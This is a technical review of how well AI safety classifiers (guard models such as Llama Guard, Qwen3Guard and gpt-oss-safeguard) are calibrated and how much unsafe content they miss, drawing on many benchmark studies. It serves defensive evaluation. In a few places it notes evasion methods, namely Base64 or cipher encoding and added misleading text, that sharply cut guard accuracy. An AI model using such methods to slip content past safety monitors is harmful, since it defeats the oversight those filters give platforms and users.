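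Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by which of ten chatbots had written them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. Some of this spread is probably chance, since each chatbot wrote only part of the set. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is partly caused by training guard models on responses from a single model. An operator who replaces the chatbot therefore needs to measure the guard model's calibration again.

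Some guard models also judge the response partly by the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The switch to an unsafe prompt raised the share of responses labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 13 points for Llama Guard 4. It changed the share by less than one point for NemoGuard, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses.

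The same researchers measured ECE on seven benchmarks they did not use to train their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard. That model estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe, and bases its score on the difference.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest (XSTest responses) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% (BeaverTails) |
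| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% (PHTest) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% (BeaverTails) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% (OpenAI moderation) |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% (OpenAI moderation) |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both released in 2025, were no better calibrated here than the two guard models from 2024. Llama Guard 4 also made more extreme mistakes than its ECE suggests. Its negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident errors, was 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average, but its developers ran the comparison.

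Part of the calibration error may come from differences between the guard's policy and the benchmark's. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and its ECE was highest on OpenAI's benchmark, where strict mode has a much lower F1 than loose mode. If the benchmark's labellers consider an item safe but the guard's policy forbids it, a confident "unsafe" verdict counts as overconfidence.

An unfamiliar input format can worsen calibration more than an unfamiliar dataset. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents using tools and on content to be judged against a supplied policy. Every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these formats. They then retrained a small Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. Its ECE on the unfamiliar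 formats fell by 35 percentage points on average. F1 rose by 45 points, so much of the improvement in ECE probably came from labelling more items correctly.

### Two models with the same ECE

*Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark by Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology, shows that ECE is a poor guide to which mistakes a classifier makes. Hu had six open general-purpose models and four guard models label 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. The items, about half of them harmful, include jailbreak prompts, chatbot responses, everyday moral judgments and statements about social groups.

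The general-purpose models chose between (A) flagging the item and (B) not flagging it. Hu measured their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters and also asked them to rate it from 1 to 10. Two recent language models relabeled 150 of the items as a check on the benchmark labels. Their labels agreed closely with the benchmark's overall, but noticeably less on the 25 items from Aegis.

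| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE on harmful items | ECE on benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
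| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the table, missed only 9% of harmful items but had almost the same ECE as OLMo-2-7B, so an operator could not choose between those two by ECE alone.

When ECE is computed separately for harmful and benign items, OLMo's is 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones, an average of about 19%. Its overall ECE is lower, at 12.7%, because the two groups share bins, where the model's underconfidence on benign items partly offsets its overconfidence on harmful ones.

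These separate figures help find the direction of error, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier can score above zero on them. Suppose such a classifier gives 100 items a score of 0.2, and 20 of them are unsafe. It labels all 100 "safe" with a confidence of 0.8. Its accuracy on the 20 unsafe items is zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy for those items is 0.8.

The error rates also depend on the prompt. Hu tested four models on three of the benchmarks with the two letters swapped, so that (B) meant flag. Llama-3.1-8B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to 37%, so much of its tendency to flag was probably a preference for the letter A. On the benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, but its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the policy without changing the letters had less effect on the direction of error,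 although it cut Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

For the four guard models, Hu left out the benchmark of moral judgments, which is outside what they were designed to assess.

| Guard model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
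| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

All four guard models had a lower false-alarm rate and a lower ECE than the general-purpose average. But Llama Guard 3 missed about a third of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed half. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were items it wasn't instructed to catch. WildGuard and Aegis had the lowest miss rates, but their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guard models' average ECE was 13%.

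Hu also calculated which model would have the lowest weighted error at various prevalences. At 1% prevalence, OLMo has the lowest even if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, because it flags so few benign items. With that weighting, its errors are equivalent to about 0.15 false alarms per item. Releasing everything unchecked would be equivalent to 0.10, so none of the six models would be worth using on such traffic at its default cut-off.

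*Safety-Flag* has other limits. Its items are short, in English and split evenly between harmful and benign, and each benchmark has only about 200, too few to measure small differences. Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024, so their error rates don't indicate how current models perform. The most recent model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, missed 19.4% of harmful items and flagged 9.7% of benign ones. Hu could not compute its token-based ECE because OpenAI's API does not expose the token probabilities.

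### What temperature scaling changes

On average, the six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* were 94% confident and 74% accurate. Temperature scaling corrects this kind of general overconfidence by dividing the logits by a fitted number, $T$. If $z$ is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", the new score is

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The operator chooses the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

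Dividing every $z$ by the same positive number keeps the items in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Scaling also keeps the sign of each $z$, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5 and no label changes at that cut-off. The ranking of items by confidence does not change either.

Temperature scaling can change which items cross any fixed threshold other than 0.5. For example, an item with a raw score of 0.001 has a $z$ of −6.91. At a temperature of 6, this becomes −1.15, and the score rises to 0.24. Suppose the operator has considered how bad each kind of error is and decided to flag anything with at least a 5% chance of being unsafe. The system would release this item without scaling but flag it with scaling. At this temperature, a threshold of 0.05 on the scaled score equals a raw threshold of about 0.00000002.

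The operator could have flagged exactly the same items by setting that tiny threshold directly on the raw scores. Temperature scaling puts the scores on a scale where, if the fit is good, a threshold derived from the relative harm of misses and false alarms has its intended meaning. It does not help the classifier tell unsafe content from safe content.

Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the pooled *Safety-Flag* items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

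| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the false-positive or miss rates. OLMo still missed 54% of harmful items, even though its ECE after scaling was 4.8%. Llama-3.1-8B was biased towards flagging as well as overconfident, which is probably why it had the most calibration error left. Temperature scaling cannot correct that bias because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Correcting it would also require adding a constant to $z$, as some recalibration methods do, and this can change labels.

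Guard models can improve too. Na reports that a single temperature lowered ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

The improvement was much smaller when Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and used it on all the others. On prompts, no guard model's average ECE fell by more than 2.2 percentage points. On responses, eight of the nine models improved, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The ninth, MD-Judge, had been the best calibrated, but its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The difference from Hu's results is probably due mostly to the data. Hu fitted and tested on random halves of the same pool, which had the same mix of content, whereas Liu and colleagues tested on datasets with other kinds of content and other labelling rules. An operator that fits a temperature on a public benchmark and applies it to its own traffic is in the same situation as Liu and colleagues.

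*From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports a more extreme case among detectors for prompt injection, in which text smuggles instructions into an AI system. The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.0107, which means it gave them, on average, about a 99% probability of being benign. Temperature scaling made those scores less extreme but did not catch any of the missed attacks at a cut-off of 0.5. On a mixture of unfamiliar datasets, the detector still had an ECE of 57% after scaling.

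### Contextual calibration

Temperature scaling needs labelled examples, which an operator with a new product may not have. Contextual calibration works without them. The operator gives the classifier a message with no content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. For each real message, the operator then divides each label's probability by the value recorded for that label and rescales the results to add up to 1. The idea is that a blank message provides no evidence, so any preference for one label must be bias.

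Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guard models, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. WildGuard's rose from 14.4% to 24.1% because the correction was so large. The model assigned a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every item and classified anything with a raw unsafe score above 0.005 as unsafe. Its ECE fell to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every request is harmful, but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's benchmark, which also contains safe items.

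On responses, the method made seven of the nine guard models worse, and MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. The premise is also questionable, because a blank message is safe, as is most of what a platform receives. A classifier that leans towards "safe" when it has no evidence may therefore be behaving correctly.

Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which replaces the score for a blank message with the average score on a batch of unlabelled items. On prompts, it did worse than contextual calibration for most of the guard models. It is especially unsuitable for rare harms. If the average score is 0.01, the method turns a score of 0.01 into 0.5, as if half the traffic were unsafe.

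### Sending the least certain items to reviewers

Operators also use confidence to decide which items a person should read. This choice depends on the ranking of items by confidence, so a classifier with a poor ECE can still be useful, and temperature scaling makes no difference for this purpose. Hu removed the items with the lowest confidence from each model's workload and measured the error rate on the rest.

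| Model | Error rate with no review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Reviewing half the items cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo had one of the two lowest ECEs before scaling, but it was often as confident in its misses as in its correct labels. Na found a larger effect for ResponseGuard, whose error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it handled only the half of items it was more confident about. The error rate fell to 4.1% on text and 8.4% on items with images.

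These rates combine misses with false alarms, and half the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful, so the rates do not estimate how much unsafe content a platform would release. Many platforms would also be unable to review half of their items, which at one million items a day would mean 500,000 human decisions. Reviewers would seldom see confident misses like those in the prompt-injection study, because an attack scored as 99% likely to be benign is rarely among the items with the least certain scores.

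A model's best-calibrated score may not be the best at ranking its errors. In *Safety-Flag*, written confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities for all six models (8.6% compared with 19.5% for Qwen2.5-7B), but token probabilities were better at separating right labels from wrong ones for every model. Agreement among five sampled answers, which worked best on the science and mathematics questions that Müller and colleagues used, ranked errors worst for five of the six. An operator choosing items for review would do better with token probabilities, despite their higher ECE.

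### Correcting for prevalence

The item's new probability of 0.24, up from 0.001, may still be wrong. If the operator fitted the temperature on data that was half unsafe, as in *Safety-Flag*, then 0.24 is correct only for traffic that is also half unsafe. It would be too high on a platform where only 1% of items are unsafe.

Of 100 items with a score of 0.24 in the half-unsafe data, about 24 are unsafe and 76 are safe. On the platform, unsafe items are 50 times rarer than in that data, and safe ones are 1.98 times as common. Scaling the counts to match gives 0.48 unsafe items and about 150 safe ones, so about 0.3% of the platform's items with this score are unsafe.

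The general rule multiplies the odds by a ratio of prevalences. If $\pi$ is the prevalence in the data behind the score and $\pi'$ is the prevalence on the platform, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If prevalence is 50% in the fitting data and 1% on the platform, the ratio of the platform's prior odds to those in the fitting data is 0.0101. A score of 0.24 corresponds to odds of 0.316, which become 0.0032 when multiplied by this ratio, or a probability of about 0.003. At a threshold of 0.05, temperature scaling caused this item to be flagged instead of released, and the prevalence correction causes it to be released again.

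With only the temperature adjustment, the 5% rule flags items with raw scores above 0.00000002. Correcting for prevalence as well raises that threshold to about 0.99995. An operator relying on intuition would probably not have chosen either threshold.

The correction adds the same number to every item's log-odds (here, −4.6), so it leaves the ranking unchanged, as temperature scaling does. But it can change labels at a cut-off of 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do. An item with a probability of 0.9 in the half-unsafe data drops to 0.08, and only items above 0.99 remain more likely unsafe than safe.

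*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the correction from Bayes' theorem. The correction is valid only if the platform and the fitting data differ solely in prevalence, meaning that unsafe items on the platform resemble those in the fitting data, and so do safe items. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a change in prevalence from a change in the relationship between content and label, such as one caused by a new policy, which is generally hard to adjust for.

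Safety benchmarks often violate the assumption. The safe items in XSTest, for example, deliberately resemble unsafe ones, whereas most safe messages on a platform look harmless. Safe items will therefore get doubtful scores less often on the platform than in the benchmark, so a platform item that scores 0.24 is more likely to be unsafe than the calculated 0.3%.

The operator also has to know what prevalence the original score reflects. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), this is normally the class balance of the training or calibration data, but if the developer weighted the classes during training, the weights determine it. LLaDA-Guard's formula explicitly assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common. If the operator only prompts a general-purpose model, the starting prevalence is unknown, so the operator first has to recalibrate the model on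 labelled data.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a substitute that needs no labels. They studied models that return probabilities for a list of options without writing text, including a commercial one called Jev. They used the average of Jev's predictions as its starting prevalence and estimated the new prevalence from its scores on the new data, with a method they trace to Saerens and colleagues in 2002. To isolate the effect of prevalence, they resampled labelled test sets so that only the class frequencies changed.

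On a hate-speech dataset, Jev had an ECE of 27.9% before any shift in prevalence. After the shift, the label-free correction lowered ECE by 1.8 percentage points, while recalibration on labelled examples lowered it much further. The model's average predictions were far from the true class frequencies, so they made a poor starting point. Overall, changes in prevalence mattered less than the models' existing calibration error. However, Iqbal and colleagues drew their main conclusions from moderate shifts, and moving from a benchmark where half the content is unsafe to a platform where 1% is unsafe is a severe shift.

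A classifier's scores can be well calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another, so a developer's published ECE does not carry over to an operator whose policy, traffic format or prevalence of harmful content is different. Recalibrating on all of the platform's traffic together is not enough if the operator wants to rely on the scores for a single language or type of harm, because overestimates in one group can cancel out underestimates in another.

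When unsafe content is rare, ECE can be low even if the classifier greatly underestimates the rate of unsafe content, and even if ECE is measured on the right population. Suppose a platform releases 900,000 items with an average score of 0.003, but 0.6% of them are unsafe. The classifier's average confidence in "safe" is 99.7% and its accuracy is 99.4%, a gap of only 0.3 percentage points. Yet the operator would expect to release 2,700 unsafe items and would actually release 5,400.

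## How much unsafe content do current classifiers miss?

In published tests, current classifiers miss anywhere from under 10% to over 75% of unsafe content, and results for a single model can vary almost as widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 6% of unsafe queries in one 2026 test and 75% of unsafe prompts in another. The two tests used different content, different policies and different ways of deciding what was unsafe. An operator therefore has to check all three before relying on a published miss rate.

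### Fourteen guard models on one benchmark

The 75% comes from the largest of these tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models at their default settings on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. DuoGuard, EthicalEye, PoliteGuard and MetaHateBERT are conventional classifiers, and the others generate their verdicts as text. The false-positive rates in the last column are calculated from the reported recall and precision and the number of safe and unsafe prompts.

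| Model | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
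| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But a program that flagged every prompt would rank first on that measure, with 100% recall, and its F1 of 70.7% would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models. Qwen3Guard has a recall of 84.0% but also flags nearly half of the safe prompts. If that rate held on a platform with a million items, 1% of them unsafe, the model would flag about 455,000 safe items.

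The same problem affects the study's claim that larger models are not safer. The correlation between size and recall was 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 14 models. But the models' false-positive rates range from 7% to 54%, so their recall reflects both how well they separate safe from unsafe content and how readily they flag content.

The study's chart of correct and incorrect verdicts implies a false-positive rate of about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but three of its tables imply 7%. The lower figure is more likely to be right because the tables agree with one another.

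Recall also varied greatly by type of harm. The average below covers all 14 models.

| Category | Average recall | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 97.7% | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Violence | 71% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 36.5% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89.2% | 32.8% | 34.1% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 26.8% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82.2% | 57.4% | 22.0% |
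| Harassment | 54% | 77.8% | 18.6% | 22.9% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76.3% | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| Threats | 43% | 72.6% | 20.5% | 11.4% |

The kinds of unsafe content a classifier misses vary by model. EthicalEye caught 92% of profanity and 19% of violence, while MD-Judge caught 43% of profanity and 99% of violence. An overall recall figure is therefore of little use to an operator whose unsafe traffic is mostly of one kind.

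Differences between the datasets may explain part of the gap in recall between categories. There are only 173 suicide and self-harm items, and all of them come from BeaverTails, a dataset labelled by people. Most of the threats and profanity come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text snippets with automatic toxicity scores. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of the unsafe items from BeaverTails and 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts, and all but three of the models caught a larger share from BeaverTails.

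### A threshold inside a label

Qwen3Guard ranks first because Harsh and colleagues scored it in strict mode, which counts its "controversial" label as unsafe. They also report its results in loose mode.

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (loose mode) | 46.75% | 89.12% | 7% |
| Unsafe (strict mode) | 83.97% | 68.79% | 46% |

Qwen3Guard's answers are identical in both rows, but moving the cut-off by one label changes its recall by 37 percentage points and takes it from tenth place to first.

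Qwen3Guard's loose mode also allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, because both flag about 7% of safe prompts. In this mode, Qwen3Guard caught 1.9 times as many unsafe prompts as gpt-oss-safeguard. The study's figure of 3.4 times compares gpt-oss-safeguard with Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which raised more than six times as many false alarms.

Harsh and colleagues consider the extra false alarms an acceptable tradeoff. Their figures imply that the model labeled about 30,200 prompts "controversial" and that 53% of these were unsafe, compared with 55% of the whole benchmark and 41% of all prompts the model did not label "unsafe". A "controversial" prompt was therefore about as likely to be unsafe as one drawn at random from the benchmark. If the model labeled safe and unsafe items "controversial" at the same rates in a setting where 1% of items are unsafe, strict mode would produce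 about 100 additional false alarms for each additional unsafe item it caught.

### Labels from another classifier

All of the benchmark's safe prompts and 73% of its unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts. Their labels are based on scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. Each RealToxicityPrompts item has two parts, a prompt and the text that followed it. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two parts' scores for each of seven kinds of toxicity and labeled the item unsafe if any average exceeded 0.5. Recall on most of the benchmark therefore measures agreement with another classifier.

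The guard models, however, judged only the prompts. If a mild prompt scores 0.2 and its continuation scores 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the item counts as unsafe, so a guard model that passes the prompt is marked as missing unsafe content. A prompt that scores 0.9 can also count as safe if its continuation is harmless, and flagging it then counts as a false alarm.

The cut-off also falls where the data is densest. By the study's count, 56% of the RealToxicityPrompts items scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Harsh and colleagues' threshold-sensitivity test varies the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, which relabels the prompts but leaves every model's verdicts unchanged. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the share of the benchmark labelled unsafe from 91% to 24% and raises Qwen3Guard's recall from 71% to 92%. The ranking of the best models stays the same, but the test doesn't measure what would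 happen if an operator changed a guard model's own threshold.

Borderline labels probably account for many of the false alarms. More than half of the "safe" prompts scored between 0.4 and 0.5, just under the cut-off. The safe prompts in *TWGuard* had scored low in an automatic screening, and the larger Qwen3Guard 8B flagged only 3.9% of them in strict mode. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of another set of harmless prompts. The languages and model sizes differ too, but a false-positive rate clearly depends on how borderline the safe prompts are. An operator's own safe traffic may be easier or harder to classify than any of these sets.

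Relabelling can reduce such mismatches. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) applies a single list of 15 categories to 32,460 items from nine public datasets, using several language models and human adjudicators. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a smaller audit that reversed labels that contradicted the classifier's policy. The paper notes that the original labels were often correct under the datasets' own definitions of "unsafe", which differed from the policy's.

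### Why gpt-oss-safeguard scored so low

A recall of 24.9% is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI published when it released the model. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives gpt-oss-safeguard-20b an F1 of 82.9% on the moderation dataset that the company released in 2022 and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to a chatbot. The report does not break these down into recall and precision, but F1 sets a floor. Even if every flag had been correct, recall $R$ would have to satisfy

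$$R \ge \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

which gives at least 71% on OpenAI's dataset and 67% on ToxicChat. In the 14-model study, the same model's F1 was 38.0%.

The evaluations used different policies. For its own dataset, OpenAI used its internal safety policies, one of them adapted to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies. Harsh and colleagues used a separate policy prompt for each category of harm but do not include the prompts in their paper. The choice of policy matters a great deal for a model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy it receives. For instance, the policy in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* does not mention profanity and permits a romantic scene between consenting adults. A classifier that followed this policy perfectly would be scored as missing much of the profanity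 and some of the sexual content in the 14-model benchmark.

The way a test prompts a model can matter as much as the policy. GuardReasoner's developers trained it to reason before giving a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that asked for one word. Its 51.1% recall may therefore not reflect its performance when used as intended. OpenAI's report also suggests that applying several policies at once is hard for gpt-oss-safeguard. The 20b model got every policy's label right for only 43.6% of items. The test is strict, since one wrong label fails the whole item, and GPT-5 with reasoning did no better, at 43.2%.

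The results by dataset narrow down why the model missed unsafe content. It caught 81% of the unsafe prompts from HarmBench and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, both collections of explicit requests for harmful help, so Harsh and colleagues' set-up could evidently detect plain requests. Its recall was 36% on BeaverTails and 20% on RealToxicityPrompts, where the text often contains no request.

Borderline labels explain little of this shortfall. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 limits the unsafe label to the most toxic snippets, but the study's figures imply that the model still caught only about 27% of those from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective's scores also cannot explain the low recall on BeaverTails, which has human labels. BeaverTails' original labels apply to a question and its answer together, so some of the questions may be harmless on their own. However, Qwen3Guard flagged 95% of the same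 items, probably in part because it flags content readily.

The main cause therefore seems most likely to be a mismatch between how the benchmark and the policy prompts define harm, though the model may instead be weak at detecting toxic text that makes no request. The published evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require running the model on the same items under each policy and having people label a sample of those items under each policy.

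A policy-reading model also has limits that a different benchmark would not remove. OpenAI suggests considering a trained classifier for more complex risks, since one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides some support. Its classifier had an F1 of 83.7% on ToxicChat after training on that dataset, compared with the 79.9% that OpenAI reports, although the two may have used different versions of the data. The same design had an F1 of only about 70% on ToxicChat when trained on two other safety datasets, so the advantage came from training data that matched the test.

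*TWGuard* reports a larger gain from training on local data. Llama Guard 3 caught 56.4% of unsafe prompts from Taiwanese sources and flagged 2.6% of safe ones. About 69% of the prompts it missed were phrased as casual, gossip-style questions of a kind common on Taiwanese forums. Fine-tuning it on about 16,000 local examples raised recall to 94.0% and cut the false-positive rate to 0.2%. The test items came from the same pool as the training data, so the improvement on other Taiwanese traffic would probably be smaller.

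### Responses, other languages and newer models

The 14-model study covers only English prompts. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Turkish, against rules extracted from regional AI laws and guidelines. Some queries break a rule openly, while others disguise the violation as a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. The responses are deliberately borderline. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

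| Model | Open queries | Disguised queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each item, while the other two models applied their built-in policies. Unlike in the 14-model study, gpt-oss-safeguard beat Qwen3Guard by a wide margin, but much of that margin reflects the fact that only gpt-oss-safeguard received the rules. Some of the rules concern duties in developing and deploying AI, which a general guard model would not be expected to enforce.

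In responses, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 56% of violations even though it had the right rule, so missing rules cannot explain those results. BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues trained on the benchmark's training queries, missed 51%. Zhao and colleagues also tested the disguised queries with added text designed to mislead the guard, and gpt-oss-safeguard's recall fell from 72% to 43%.

Some of the labels may be wrong. Five language models judged each item against its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept only items on which at least four agreed, which removes the most disputed cases. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. If some items labeled as subtle violations are not violations, true recall on responses could be noticeably higher than 44%.

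More conventional content gives a better picture. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts, chatbots' final responses, and the reasoning traces that preceded them. It reports how often the best-balanced models missed unsafe content and how often they flagged safe content.

| Content | Best-balanced model | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
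| Prompts | PolyGuard 8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Final responses | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning traces | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |

Roughly one unsafe item in ten still got through. Some attacks also work nearly every time, though the averages don't show this. Encoding prompts with a simple cipher or in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text, cut PolyGuard's F1 on prompts from 91.2% to 4.6%. Most of the 18 models did better in Chinese than in English, but the two sets contain different prompts, so this does not show that Chinese is easier.

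Wu and colleagues drew the unsafe prompts from one collection and the safe ones from another, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. Their labels came from a majority vote of three language models. Their results for ShieldGemma contradict earlier ones. In *TRACE*, it flagged safe content far more often than it missed unsafe content, whereas in the 14-model study and *Safety-Flag* it missed about half of the unsafe items and rarely flagged safe ones. ShieldGemma judges content against a guideline supplied with each request, so different guidelines may have caused the reversal.

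Detection rates still vary by category in newer general-purpose models. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested models on 100 harmful prompt-and-response pairs in each of 11 categories. Detection ranged from 71% to 99% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, from 85% to 100% for Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode, and from 64% to almost 100% for GPT-5.2. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 caught only 35% of the items labelled as graphic violence in OpenAI's 2022 dataset, even though violence is comparatively easy to recognize and the prompt stated the criterion.

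Classifiers can miss even more unsafe content in specialist subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) fixed the false-positive rate at 1% and measured recall on prompts about finance, medicine and law. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, caught 48% of the unsafe financial prompts and 21% of the medical ones. Newer classifiers do better on ordinary requests and responses when false positives are limited, as Iris Content Guard did at a 5% rate. But an operator of a medical chatbot would need to test the classifier on medical content.

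### What a recall figure has to state

A published recall figure is usable only if a reader can tell which policy the classifier applied, what population of items it saw, who or what labelled them, and where the threshold lay, and if a false-positive rate and an interval accompany it. *TWGuard* provides enough to write such a statement for Llama Guard 3:

- Policy and threshold: Llama Guard's own categories, with the model's default verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".
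- Population: 665 prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a Taiwanese forum, 20% of them unsafe, including unsafe variants that a language model wrote.
- Label source: human annotators for the unsafe prompts, and mostly low scores from two automatic classifiers for the safe ones.
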